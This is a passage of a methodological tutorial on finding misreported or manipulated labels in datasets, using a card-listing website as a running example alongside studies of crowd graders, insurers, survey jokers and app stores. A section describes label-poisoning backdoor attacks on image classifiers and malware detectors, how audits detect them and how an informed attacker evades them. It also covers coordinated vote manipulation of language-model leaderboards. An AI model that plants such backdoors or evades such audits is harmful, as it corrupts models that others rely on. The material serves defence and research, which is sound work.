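A correct label on an unusual item often looks like an error. In the 2021 study, the flagged labels that people judged correct included those on a photo of an airplane taken from inside the cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. Zhu and colleagues point out that a correctly labeled rare item may be harder for a network to learn than a common mistake, so scores based on training can also make such items look like errors.

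Suppose 1,000 of the cards on the website are more than a century old, and 20 of those are truly mint. Nearly all their neighbors are worn cards labeled "good" or "poor", so a vote would flag most of the 20. If the researcher deletes them, a classifier trained on the rest will learn that old cards are almost never mint, and it will underrate the next mint one.

Srikanth and colleagues removed suspicious labels from two real datasets, one of chest X-rays and one of satellite images, with mixed results. They didn't know which training labels were wrong, so they retrained a classifier and tested it on images that experts had labeled. With only 5% of the satellite images, removal raised the AUC for landfills by 6 points. With 5% of the X-rays, it raised the AUC for an enlarged heart by 3 points but lowered it slightly for fluid in the lungs. With more data, the benefits mostly disappeared, and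 removal seemed to make the classifier worse at detecting one lung condition. Each image could have several labels, and removing only the suspicious ones worked better than discarding the whole image.

It is safer to have someone check the flagged items before deleting any, starting with rare classes and unusual kinds of item. It also helps to compare the effect of removing the flagged items with the effect of removing the same number of random items. Li and colleagues made this comparison in 22 tests with image labels. Removing the flagged items always improved accuracy, by 12 points on average, while removing random items changed it by less than 2 points. However, they measured accuracy against correct labels. If a researcher has only the recorded labels and also removes flagged items from the test set, the score will nearly always rise, because this removes items whose labels disagreed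 with the classifier, whether or not those labels were wrong.

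## Compare users and look for coordinated distortion

Knowing who supplied each label lets you compare users as well as items. If a seller labels 90 of 100 cards "mint", and other sellers use that label for about a third of similar-looking cards, the seller either has an unusually good collection or exaggerates. Any one of those listings would look unremarkable. Comparing users can also show whether those with something to gain label differently from other users, and whether separate accounts make the same mistakes.

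### When several people label the same item

Suppose three graders, A, B and C, each label the same 20 cards:

| Number of cards | A | B | C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Mint | Mint | Mint | Mint |
| 1 | Not mint | Mint | Mint | Mint |
| 5 | Not mint | Mint | Not mint | Not mint |
| 5 | Not mint | Not mint | Mint | Not mint |

A majority vote treats the graders as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's reliability from the labels alone. They had patient records in mind, where the true answer is often unavailable. The unknowns in their model, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write out in full, are the share of items in each class and a separate transition matrix for each person. One round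 of the estimation goes like this:

1. Start from the majority vote, which makes 10 cards mint and 10 not mint.
2. Treat those answers as true and work out each grader's error rates. A calls 90% of the mint cards "mint" and none of the others. B and C call all the mint cards "mint", but also half of the others.
3. Use those rates to reconsider each card. For the disputed card in the second row, multiply the share of cards in each class by each grader's chance of giving the label they gave. This gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 for mint and 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for not mint. The chance that the card is mint is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.175, or 29%.
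4. Return to step 2, using these probabilities in place of the votes.

After a second round, the disputed card's chance of being mint falls to 9%. The result differs from the majority's label because B and C often say "mint" about cards that aren't. The procedure gave B and C error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Pullin and colleagues warn that it often produces such rates, which are seldom plausible. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that people are right about 60% of the time.

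Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, turn the error rates for a two-class field into one score per person:

(share of mint cards called "mint" + share of other cards called "not mint" − 1)²

A scores 0.81, and B and C score 0.25. Someone who clicks at random and someone who calls every card "mint" both score 0, so you can't infer a motive from a low score. Someone who always gives the opposite of the truth scores 1, because their labels are perfectly informative once reversed. The Dawid-Skene method can detect one such person and correct their labels, as long as most of the others are honest.

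The method has little to work with when most items have only one or two labels. CROWDLAB, which Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, in *Utilizing supervised models to infer consensus labels and their quality from data*, developed for such datasets, adds a classifier. It takes a weighted average:

chance of a class = (*w*₀ × classifier's probability + Σ *wⱼ* × grader *j*'s probability) ÷ (*w*₀ + Σ *wⱼ*)

A grader's label gives the chosen class a probability equal to the average rate at which graders agree with the majority, say 80%. Each grader's weight is 1 − (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *m*), where *s* is how often the grader agrees with others on the same items and *m* is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. For the classifier, *s* is its accuracy against the majority vote, and the whole weight is multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item.

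Suppose *m* is 50%, graders agree with each other 80% of the time, the classifier is 90% accurate and cards have four labels on average. Each grader then has a weight of 0.6 and the classifier has a weight of 1.6. If a card's only label is "mint" and the classifier gives it a 10% chance of being mint, the combined chance is 29%. If eight graders all label the card "mint", the combined chance rises to about 63%.

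Goh and colleagues tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos labeled by 511 people, a group chosen to include the least accurate labelers. With the weaker of two classifiers, the 100 consensus labels that CROWDLAB rated least reliable contained errors at 18 times the normal rate, compared with 13 times for Dawid-Skene and 6 times for simple agreement between labelers. But the classifier alone reached 19 times, so using the individual labels as well did not improve error detection among the 100 lowest-rated labels.

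### When the graders share a motive

Step 3 multiplies the graders' probabilities together, which is correct only if their mistakes are independent once the true class is known. Suppose B and C both have a stake in the sale. Of 20 new cards, ten are mint, five are good and valuable, and five are good and cheap. A labels them all honestly, while B and C call the valuable ones "mint". The majority vote then labels 15 cards mint, so A appears to miss a third of them, and B and C appear perfect. Step 3 gives the five valuable cards a 100% chance of being mint, and further rounds don't change that.

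CROWDLAB does no better. It gives A, the only honest grader, a weight of zero because A agrees with the others 75% of the time, no more often than someone who always guesses "mint". The classifier can't help much if it was trained on the majority votes, since it will have learned that valuable cards are mint. Goh and colleagues leave collusion between labelers to future work.

Labelers can make the same mistakes without any motive to do so. Researchers increasingly use panels of language models to judge text, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that these models share training data and model families, so their errors may not be independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth only about two independent judges. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth *n*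 ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so a correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce nine to two. On one set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the Dawid-Skene method labeled 70.7% correctly and a simple majority vote 72.0%.

A few labelers with different interests are therefore better than many with the same interest. If a card's seller and a buyer seeking a refund both call it "mint", their agreement is strong evidence, because the buyer would gain from denying it.

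### Compare users who gain from a label with users who don't

On the card website, each card has one seller and one label, so the graders' methods don't apply. But suppose some members use the site only to catalog cards they aren't selling. They have less reason to exaggerate, so a researcher can use them for a comparison by incentive:

1. Divide the users by whether they gained from the label.
2. Train a classifier on most of those who gained nothing, and hold out the rest.
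3. Predict labels for the held-out users and for the sellers.
4. In each group, count how often the recorded label is higher than the prediction and how often it is lower.
5. Test the difference between the groups by resampling whole users, since one prolific seller could otherwise account for it.

The results might look like this:

| Group | Recorded condition is higher than predicted | Recorded condition is lower than predicted | Net lean |
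|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out catalogers | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Sellers | 17% | 7% | +10 points |

The classifier is wrong about a fifth of the catalogers' cards, but its predictions are too high as often as they are too low. The sellers' labels tend to be higher than its predictions. The row for the held-out catalogers is essential because a classifier that favors common classes can make labels look skewed even when everyone is honest.

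Real misreporting often skews in one direction. *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys* describes a check of American high school students' self-reported heights. The students overstated their height by 2.7 inches on average, and 39.5% overstated it by three inches or more, while only 4% understated it.

This comparison can work even if most sellers exaggerate, because the classifier is never trained on their labels. The comparison estimates how far the sellers' labels are skewed overall, but it doesn't identify which labels are false.

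The main weakness is that the groups may differ in other ways. People may put their best cards up for sale, and the photos may not fully show the difference. Sellers may also take sharper photos or know more about grading, and catalogers may exaggerate out of pride. A researcher can look into these explanations in several ways:

- **Repeat the comparison on the reference field.** If the classifier also does worse on the sellers' team labels, the listings probably differ for reasons unrelated to motive.
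- **Follow the same people.** A collector who starts selling can be compared with their own earlier labels.
- **Vary the reward.** If sellers exaggerate for money, the lean should be larger where "mint" adds $100 to the price than where it adds $1.

The comparison would have been difficult on DonorsChoose even if teachers had set the poverty level, because every teacher who posted a project wanted it funded.

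### A test on medical insurers

*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang et al., 2025) applies a version of this comparison to Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people. The government pays private insurers more for sicker patients, so the insurers gain from recording extra diagnoses. Patients whom the government insures directly provide a comparison group without that incentive. But a higher diagnosis rate among privately insured patients doesn't prove that insurers are lying. Insurers say they screen more and find illnesses that others miss, which would also raise the rate.

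Zapzalka and colleagues separate the two explanations by looking at what happens afterwards. A real illness affects a patient's risk of death, but a false entry in the records doesn't. Suppose a diagnosis raises the risk of dying within a year by 20 percentage points among government-insured patients, but by only 15 points among an insurer's otherwise similar patients. If the illness is equally dangerous in both groups, then

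share of false diagnoses = (20 − 15) ÷ 20 = 25%

because a quarter of the insurer's diagnosed patients don't have the illness and so don't have the extra risk.

The study sample was people who had just switched from government to private insurance, so that the medical histories used for adjustment came from before the switch. Diagnoses that don't affect payments served as reference fields. For the two reference diagnoses tested, the estimated rate of false entries was indistinguishable from zero, as it should have been. For two diagnoses that raise payments, it was clearly above zero. When five insurers were analyzed separately using one of these payment-raising diagnoses, two had rates clearly above zero.

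Simpler methods failed the check on the reference diagnoses. One method didn't adjust for differences between patients and estimated high rates of false entries for all four diagnoses, including the unpaid ones. Another compared how often each group received a diagnosis and estimated negative rates for all four. A third looked for unusual individual records but couldn't separate false entries from real ones, because a false diagnosis can look plausible.

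Nobody knew the true rates, so the clean result on the reference diagnoses is the best evidence that the method worked. The method still assumes that no unmeasured difference between patients affects both their illnesses and their risk of death, which the data can't confirm. It also needs a consequence that depends on the truth and not on the label. Refund requests on the card website would be a poor choice, because buyers complain more when a seller has promised "mint". The price a card fetches when its next buyer inspects it in person would be better.

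*Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) presents an earlier method that ranks insurers by their tendency to game the payments, without estimating how much each one games them. The method assumes gaming explains all the differences between insurers, and it ignores the quality of their care. The paper warns that people could use such a ranking to make unfounded accusations, especially against those least able to respond. The same caution applies to ranking sellers, many of whom have too few listings for a reliable estimate.

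### Joking and careless answers

Some people give false answers with nothing obvious to gain. A well-known case comes from Add Health, a large survey of American adolescents that combined a questionnaire at school with interviews at home. Fan, Miller and colleagues identified a group who were probably joking or lying when they said they were adopted (*Questionnaire and Interview Inconsistencies Exaggerated Differences Between Adopted and Nonadopted Adolescents*, 2002). Interviews with parents showed that 19% of the teenagers who said they were adopted were not (MPR News, *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens*, 2014).

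The same teenagers tended to give extreme answers about delinquent behavior. Once researchers removed them, adopted and non-adopted teenagers no longer differed significantly in drug use, drinking or skipping school. Fan and colleagues concluded that their earlier article might have substantially overstated the differences. A question about artificial limbs produced an even more lopsided result. According to Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, 253 respondents said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year, but interviewers could confirm only two.

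A few jokers can distort the results this much because they are concentrated in rare classes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 students belong to a minority, and another 100 say they do as a joke. Half of the students recorded as members are then jokers. If 10% of the real members and 80% of the jokers report heavy drug use, the minority's rate appears to be 45%.

Litman and colleagues found a similar problem in a government survey from 2020, in which 4% of respondents said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. They repeated the survey with 1,288 people and added checks for attention and honesty, including a question about whether the respondent had ever had a fatal heart attack. Every report of swallowing household cleaners came from a respondent the checks had flagged.

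Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, developed ways to test how much such respondents change a result. They rely on implausible answers to questions unrelated to the one under study. *Adolescents with same-sex interest*, a study of sexual harassment, used this approach to exclude students who claimed both to brush their teeth less than once a week and to suffer from at least six of eight physical problems at school, such as noise and dirt. The rule removed 1.6% of boys and 0.4% of girls in one group of schools. It could also have removed a few honest students who rarely brushed their teeth and attended schools in poor condition, so it is worth reporting the results with and without the excluded students.

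These checks are less useful against motivated users. Someone who answers as a joke gives strange answers in many fields, including the reference fields, but a seller who exaggerates an item's condition has good reason to give the correct team. If a user's labels are false only in fields where that benefits the user, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

### Deliberate and coordinated manipulation

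Users sometimes agree on labels in advance, perhaps to promote a product or to protest against a platform. If they label the same items, their shared mistakes can reveal the coordination. Suppose two users each disagree with the majority label on 20 of 200 items. If they work independently and all the items are equally hard, they should both disagree with the majority on about two items. If they give the same unusual label to 18, chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

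The connection may be innocent, because honest people also make the same mistakes on confusing items, as the workers who labeled deer "horse" showed. Shared mistakes are more informative on items that other users find easy. If every item has only one label, the researcher has to rely on indirect signs, such as many new accounts using identical wording or a sudden rise in one class. Honest sellers who followed the same popular guide to filling in the form can also produce those signs.

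An attacker may need to change only a few labels to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misclassify anything containing a certain signal but otherwise work normally. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies a known attack that changes 3% of the labels on the CIFAR-10 training photos without altering the photos themselves. In one version, the resulting model classified 99.7% of trucks with the signal as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary photos fell by only about three percentage points.

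Dey and Islam then tried to find the false labels without any labels known to be correct. Their main audit averages the embeddings of the photos in each recorded class and flags a photo if it is closer to another class's average than to its own. The choice of embedding mattered most. One version of the attack made the model confuse dogs with cats. On that version, checking whether each photo's label agreed with those of its nearest neighbors had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, when the embedding came from a network trained on the false labels. The AUC was 0.97 with an embedding from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen those labels.

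| Attack | Success without an audit | Success after the audit | Photos deleted | Correct labels lost to catch 90% of the false ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | 99.7% | 0.2% | 6% | 69 |
| Dogs as cats | 94.7% | 24.3% | 5% | 2,082 |

A higher detection score didn't always mean a safer model. On the dog photos, confident learning had a slightly higher AUC than the audit (0.959 compared with 0.951). But when both methods deleted the same number of photos, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after confident learning, compared with about 26% after the audit. AUC reflects the ranking of all 50,000 photos, while each method deletes only the top few thousand.

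The audit also did badly against an attacker who knew about it, finding only 1.4% of the false labels on the dog photos. The cruder neighbor check found 58.5% against the same attacker. A method's results against careless or unsuspecting users are therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once people know the site uses it.

Some common ways of choosing training data make false labels more harmful. To save computing time, a developer may keep only the examples that are hardest for a model, but these are often mislabeled. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) changed 10% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 photo dataset at random. A network trained on a random quarter of the photos reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with only 27.5% for one trained on the hardest quarter.

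Users can also manipulate labels that they don't enter themselves. Developers of malware detectors often take their training labels from antivirus programs, which anyone can influence by submitting files. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that altered files could get false labels from 13 antivirus programs at once. Eight kinds of detector trained on the results misclassified 92% of the targeted files, even though the false examples for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data. The detectors' overall scores hardly changed, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the problem. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time against the best of the six defenses tested. Agreement between the 13 programs was weak evidence because one person had supplied the file to all of them.

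### Votes on language models

Developers train language models on people's choices between two answers, and public leaderboards rank models using similar votes. These labels are especially hard to check because often only one person sees a particular pair of answers, and there is no outside fact to compare a preference with. At most, a researcher can ask whether a vote reflects the voter's actual opinion.

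A small group can change a close ranking. Suppose two models are equally good and split 10,000 honest votes evenly. If 300 more people each cast one vote for the first model regardless of the answers, it wins 51.5% of the votes. On the Elo scale, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(5,300 ÷ 5,000), or about 10 points. That is enough to reverse the order of two models less than 10 points apart.

Individual records help if each person votes many times. Someone who chooses the same model in 58 of 60 contests, when other voters choose it half the time, is either biased or very fond of its style. If the 300 people vote only once each, the researcher has to compare groups instead. For example, the researcher could compare votes from new and established accounts on the same pair of models and the same kinds of question. A gap might be due to coordination, or to a news story that brought in new users with different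 tastes.

### Labels from a script or a language model

A user with hundreds of listings may leave the labels to a script or a language model. Such labels can look better than honest ones because a program applies the same rule every time. In the sleeve example, honest sellers record "mint" for 70% of sleeved cards and 30% of loose ones, because that is how many are mint. A script might simply label every sleeved card "mint" and every loose card "not mint":

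| | Honest sellers | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible AUC | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Average neighbor agreement | 58% | 100% |
| Wrong labels | 0% | 30% |

The script's labels pass both checks perfectly, and scoring each label on its own would flag none of them. A language model may follow a more complicated rule but can have a similar effect. If it also writes the description, the text will match the label even more closely.

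Language models can also be unanimous where people are divided. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs mentioned above, meaning that they disagreed with the most common human answer. On average, about 35% of people chose the panel's wrong answer. If nine users had each relied on a different one of these models, any wrong answer that all nine shared would have looked like nine independent confirmations.

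A field that is much more predictable than people's judgments usually are deserves a closer look, because a script or language model may have filled it in. One sign of a script is that a user's labels never vary on borderline items. Another is that they all change on the same day, perhaps because someone updated the program. To look for a language model, a researcher can have several common models label the same items and check whether a user shares one model's unusual answers more often than other users do.

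A match doesn't show that the user was dishonest, because a careful seller might draft labels with a language model and then check every card. To find out whether the seller checked, the researcher can look at cards whose photos clearly show damage that the description leaves out. A program that reads only the description will label these cards as undamaged, while a seller who checks them should correct the labels.

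## Combine the signals and test the verdict

A low classifier score, a mixed plot and a lean toward the profitable label can each have innocent causes. Considering them together narrows the possible explanations and shows what to check next. In the table below, "lean" means that recorded labels differ from a classifier's predictions mostly in the profitable direction. "Motive" means that users set the label themselves and stood to gain from a false one.

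| Predictability | Shared features | Lean | Motive | Explanations still open | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Few | No | No | Uninformative features, ambiguous items, careless users or a weak classifier | Try a stronger model, then ask people to guess the labels from the same features |
| Low | Few | No | Yes | Any of the above, or distortion that the features don't show | Check random items against the truth |
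| Low | Few | Yes | Yes | Exaggeration, or better items among users who gain | Compare users by incentive, and repeat this on the reference field |
| Low | Many, but only in some classes | No | Either | Neighboring classes that overlap, or classes of very different sizes | Sample the classes equally and compare only the extremes |
| High | Few | No | Either | A classifier that relies on one clue, such as the price or a seller's favorite phrase | Remove the clue and keep each user's items together |
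| High | Many | No | No | Accurate labels, or a script that filled in the field | Look at borderline items, then check a few at random |
| High | Many | No | Yes | Accurate labels, or distortion that the classifier has learned | Predict the label from something users didn't write, then check random items |
| High | Many | Yes | Yes | Exaggeration by some users, or real differences between users | Follow the same users over time, then check random items |
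| Either | Either | Yes | No | A misread definition, a default, a changed rule or an overlooked motive | Go back to the form and its history |

The poverty level on DonorsChoose belongs in the top row because the platform very likely set it. Nemoto and Jain in effect treat it as a field that users have a motive to misreport.

### Why three checks can amount to one

Nemoto and Jain combined classifier scores, a plot and NFIS, all based on the same project texts and labels. A single harmless cause can therefore make the field fail every check. For example, if teachers write little about poverty, the classifier will do badly, the colors in the plot will mix, and few terms will stand out.

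Suppose 30% of the fields that a researcher tests are distorted, and each of three checks flags 80% of distorted fields and 20% of honest ones. If the checks make independent mistakes, all three will flag 51% of the distorted fields but only 0.8% of the honest ones. A field with three flags then has a 96% chance of being distorted. If the checks always agree, three flags are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance is only 63%. To find out how much the checks overlap, a researcher can run them on several fields with trusted labels and see whether they raise false alarms on the same fields.

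Methods for finding individual wrong labels overlap too. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods and shows that most of them probe a trained model in a few shared ways.

Agreement between two detectors of wrong labels can be hard to interpret. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) looked for misleading labels in data on 870,514 apps. Developers had used this data to train models to recognize apps that break the store's rules. An app was labeled "removed" if it disappeared between two observations and "stable" if it didn't. One detector flagged an app if the apps most similar to it mostly had the other label, and another flagged an app if its label differed from a classifier's prediction. Both detectors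 flagged 129,284 of the same apps, when chance alone would produce about 70,600. Wrong labels could explain the difference, but so could unusual apps with correct labels, because both detectors used the same descriptive data.

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues then trained a model only on apps that these two detectors and a third had all flagged. It had an AUC of 0.25 on the test apps, so it ranked them mostly backwards. They considered this their strongest evidence that the labels were inconsistent, but the low AUC comes partly from how they chose the apps. In the sleeve example, where every seller is honest, a classifier disagrees with the labels on the sleeved cards recorded as "not mint" and the loose cards recorded as "mint". A model trained only on those cards learns that sleeves mean "not mint", and its AUC on all the cards is 0.30 even though every label is right.

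The comparison with two malware scanners is better evidence because it uses different information. Apps flagged by all three detectors were only 0.43 times as common as expected among removed apps that both scanners rated as risky by the strictest standard. That fits the idea that many of the flagged apps disappeared for reasons other than malware. It doesn't show that their developers withdrew them voluntarily, since Google also removes apps for spam and other violations that these scanners may not detect.

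### An example with three label fields

Suppose a researcher has 20,000 listings from the card website. The sellers filled in all three label fields, and the form had no defaults. The researcher groups the teams by league so that every field has two classes of equal size. Condition is "mint" or "not mint", and printing is "first" or "later".

| | Team (by league) | Condition | Printing |
|---|---|---|---|
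| Typical gain from a false label | None | $40 | $30 |
| AUC from the descriptions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Neighbor agreement among embedded descriptions | 88% | 81% | 52% |
| Largest difference in rates for any word | 45 points | 38 points | 3 points |
| Sellers' lean, with predictions from photos | 0 points | +18 points | +1 point |
| Wrong labels in a random check | 0 of 60 | 30 of 100 | 0 of 60 |

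Based on the descriptions, the researcher would keep the condition labels and drop the printing labels. Printing does badly on all three text checks, and chance alone would give 50% neighbor agreement. Using a noise-injection curve based on the team field, the researcher would estimate that about 41% of the printing labels were wrong.

This is a false alarm. Sellers almost never mention the printing in their descriptions, but a small code on the back of the card identifies it. Buyers can check the code as soon as they open the envelope and demand a refund if it is wrong, so sellers record the printing correctly despite the $30.

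The text checks also miss the distortion in the condition field, because sellers who falsely choose "mint" also write "pristine". Comparing sellers with members who only catalog their cards wouldn't expose this if the predictions came from the descriptions, since a model would predict "mint" from "pristine". With predictions from photos, the sellers' labels lean upward by 18 points. That is suspicious, but their cards may really be better.

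To settle the question, the researcher buys 100 random cards and sends them to professional graders, who don't see the sellers' labels:

| | Truly mint | Truly not mint |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as "mint" | 21 | 29 |
| Recorded as "not mint" | 1 | 49 |

Of the 30 wrong labels, 29 overstate the condition. The graders also check the team and the printing code on 60 of the cards and find no errors.

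The table also shows that the false labels match the descriptions. If the errors were unrelated to the text, these error rates would limit even a perfect classifier to an AUC of about 0.70, but the researcher's classifier scored 0.90.

### How many labels to check

If 5% of the printing labels were wrong, 60 random ones would all be right only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Finding no errors in 60 is therefore good evidence that the noise rate is below 5%. For *n* labels with no errors, the upper limit with 95% confidence is

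1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is 4.9% for 60 labels. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small medical trials, where seeing no side effects in a few patients can create false confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, 3 ÷ *n*, for samples larger than 30.

The formula also gives the number of labels to check. To show that at most a share *m* of the labels are wrong, the researcher needs to check log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − *m*) labels and find no errors. That is 59 labels for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%.

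If there are errors, the Wilson method gives a range for the noise rate. With *p* as the share of checked labels that are wrong and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Labels checked | Wrong labels | Noise rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | Below 9.5% |
| 60 | 0 | Below 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | Below 1.0% |
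| 60 | 3 | 2–14% |
| 100 | 30 | 22–40% |
| 400 | 120 | 26–35% |

Very small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. In an example from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, a sample of 20 items gives a 90% confidence interval of 7% to 40% for the share of defective items.

Sixty randomly chosen labels are nearly as informative about a million listings as about 20,000, and they can rule out explanations that further analysis of the descriptions cannot.

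The sample has to be random. If sellers can refuse to send in their cards, those who exaggerated are the most likely to refuse, so the researcher should report refusals separately. A rare class needs its own sample, since 60 random labels would include only about three from a class that makes up 5% of the field. Graders may also make mistakes, so it helps to have two of them grade some of the same cards independently.

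### Why checking only flagged labels isn't enough

It is tempting to spend the whole budget on suspicious labels, because more of them will be wrong. But Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, in *AQuA* (2023), point out that experts who see only flagged labels can measure how many flags are right (precision) but not how many errors the method missed (recall). Li and colleagues show how these are connected:

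share of labels flagged = noise rate × recall ÷ precision

Suppose confident learning flags 1,000 of the 20,000 condition labels, and graders find that 40 of 100 randomly chosen flagged labels are wrong. The flagged labels then contain about 400 errors, or 2% of the dataset. The overall noise rate also depends on how many errors the method missed, which graders can't determine from the flagged cards alone. The rate is about 2.5% if the method finds 80% of all errors, but about 30% if it finds only one in fifteen.

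The researcher can solve this by also checking random unflagged labels. If 29 of 100 are wrong, and 40% of the 5% that were flagged are wrong, the overall noise rate is 5% × 40% + 95% × 29%, or about 30%.

### When nobody can check the labels

If the items no longer exist, or checking even 60 would cost too much, the researcher may still be able to find outside figures for the whole field. If graders typically find that a fifth of similar cards are mint, a site where half the listings are labeled "mint" probably has a problem.

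People with no stake in the sale could also label some of the photos. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) shows that several mediocre labelers can be as informative as one expert. For example, if five collectors each label 80% of cards correctly and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Adding labelers won't help if the photos don't show the card's condition. Su notes that if labels contain no information about the truth, no method of this kind can recover it.

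Otherwise, the researcher can report a range. Suppose half the listings say "mint", sellers never understate condition, and they call at most 30% of cards that aren't mint "mint". The true share of mint cards is then between 29% ((0.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.7) and 50%. The 30% limit is an assumption, and repeating the calculation with other values shows how much the conclusion depends on it. If the conclusion changes a lot, the verdict should be that the field's reliability is unknown.

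### What to do with a distorted field

**Dropping the field** is the simplest choice if the project doesn't need it. It is also sensible when a distorted field is only one of many inputs to a model and removing it barely affects the results.

**The labels can be treated as a record of what users claimed.** The researcher could rename the condition field "claimed condition" and use it to study how sellers advertise. The labels are accurate for that purpose because they record what sellers chose. Similarly, the Google Play labels are a good record of which apps disappeared, so a model can learn to predict disappearance from them, but they don't show which apps broke the rules.

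Su explains that estimating error rates is straightforward when some items have correct labels. In the random check, sellers called 21 of the 22 truly mint cards "mint", along with 29 of the other 78. They therefore mislabeled about 5% of the mint cards and 37% of the others, and a "mint" label has a 42% chance of being right. The researcher can use the error rates to correct totals or adjust a classifier's training.

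These rates are averages over all cards. If sellers exaggerate more when photos are blurred, the researcher needs separate rates for different kinds of card. Su argues that learning how errors depend on the features is harder than learning to predict the correct labels. A researcher with enough verified cards to learn this could instead train a classifier directly on those cards.

**Collecting the labels again** is the best option when the project needs the true condition and can afford the grading. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabeling may introduce errors. The new labelers shouldn't share the sellers' motive or see the old labels.

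A platform can remove the incentive to mislabel by setting the label itself, as DonorsChoose apparently did. It could also ask sellers for the condition in a private question that buyers never see, or let them advertise a card as mint only after a grader confirms it. These changes improve only future labels, so the researcher should record the date of any change and analyze labels from before and after it separately.

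### What cleaning does for the trained model

Another option is to keep the field but remove or change the labels that look wrong. How much this helps depends on how many labels are wrong and how well the detection method finds them.

In Li and colleagues' image tests, removing flagged items raised accuracy by 28 to 47 points when 60% of the labels were randomly wrong. With one of their networks, the gain was only about 2 points on food photos with 18% wrong labels and 0.4 points on everyday photos with 5% wrong labels.

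Goswami and colleagues found less benefit. They tested four detection methods on images, text, tables and time series, with up to 40% artificial noise. Overall, cleaning the data with three of the methods made no significant difference to the trained models. The fourth, confident learning, often made them worse. On a dataset of bean varieties with no added errors, it lowered the average F1 from 91.9 to 57.2. Confident learning did much better in Li and colleagues' tests, perhaps because Goswami and colleagues did little tuning. They also found that uniform errors were easier to detect than errors that depend on the class or the item's features, as motivated errors usually do.

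In the Google Play study, removing flagged apps never improved the model. When the team removed only the apps that all three detectors flagged, AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.790. When they removed every app whose label differed from the classifier's prediction, AUC fell to 0.768. However, the test labels had the same flaws as the training labels, so a model that got better at recognizing rule-breaking could have scored worse. Srikanth and colleagues, who had correct test labels, caution that models trained on automatically cleaned data don't perform as well as models trained on perfectly labeled data.

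Flipping flagged labels can work better than deleting them, but only if most of the flags are right. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared the two approaches on text datasets. Flipping worked better for labels that a language model strongly disagreed with. When the labels were chosen at random, deleting worked better because flipping mostly turned correct labels into false ones.

The flags in the card example aren't accurate enough for either approach. Deleting all 1,000 flagged labels would remove about 400 false labels and 600 correct ones, and the noise rate would fall only from 30% to 29.5%. Flipping all 1,000 would raise it to 31%.
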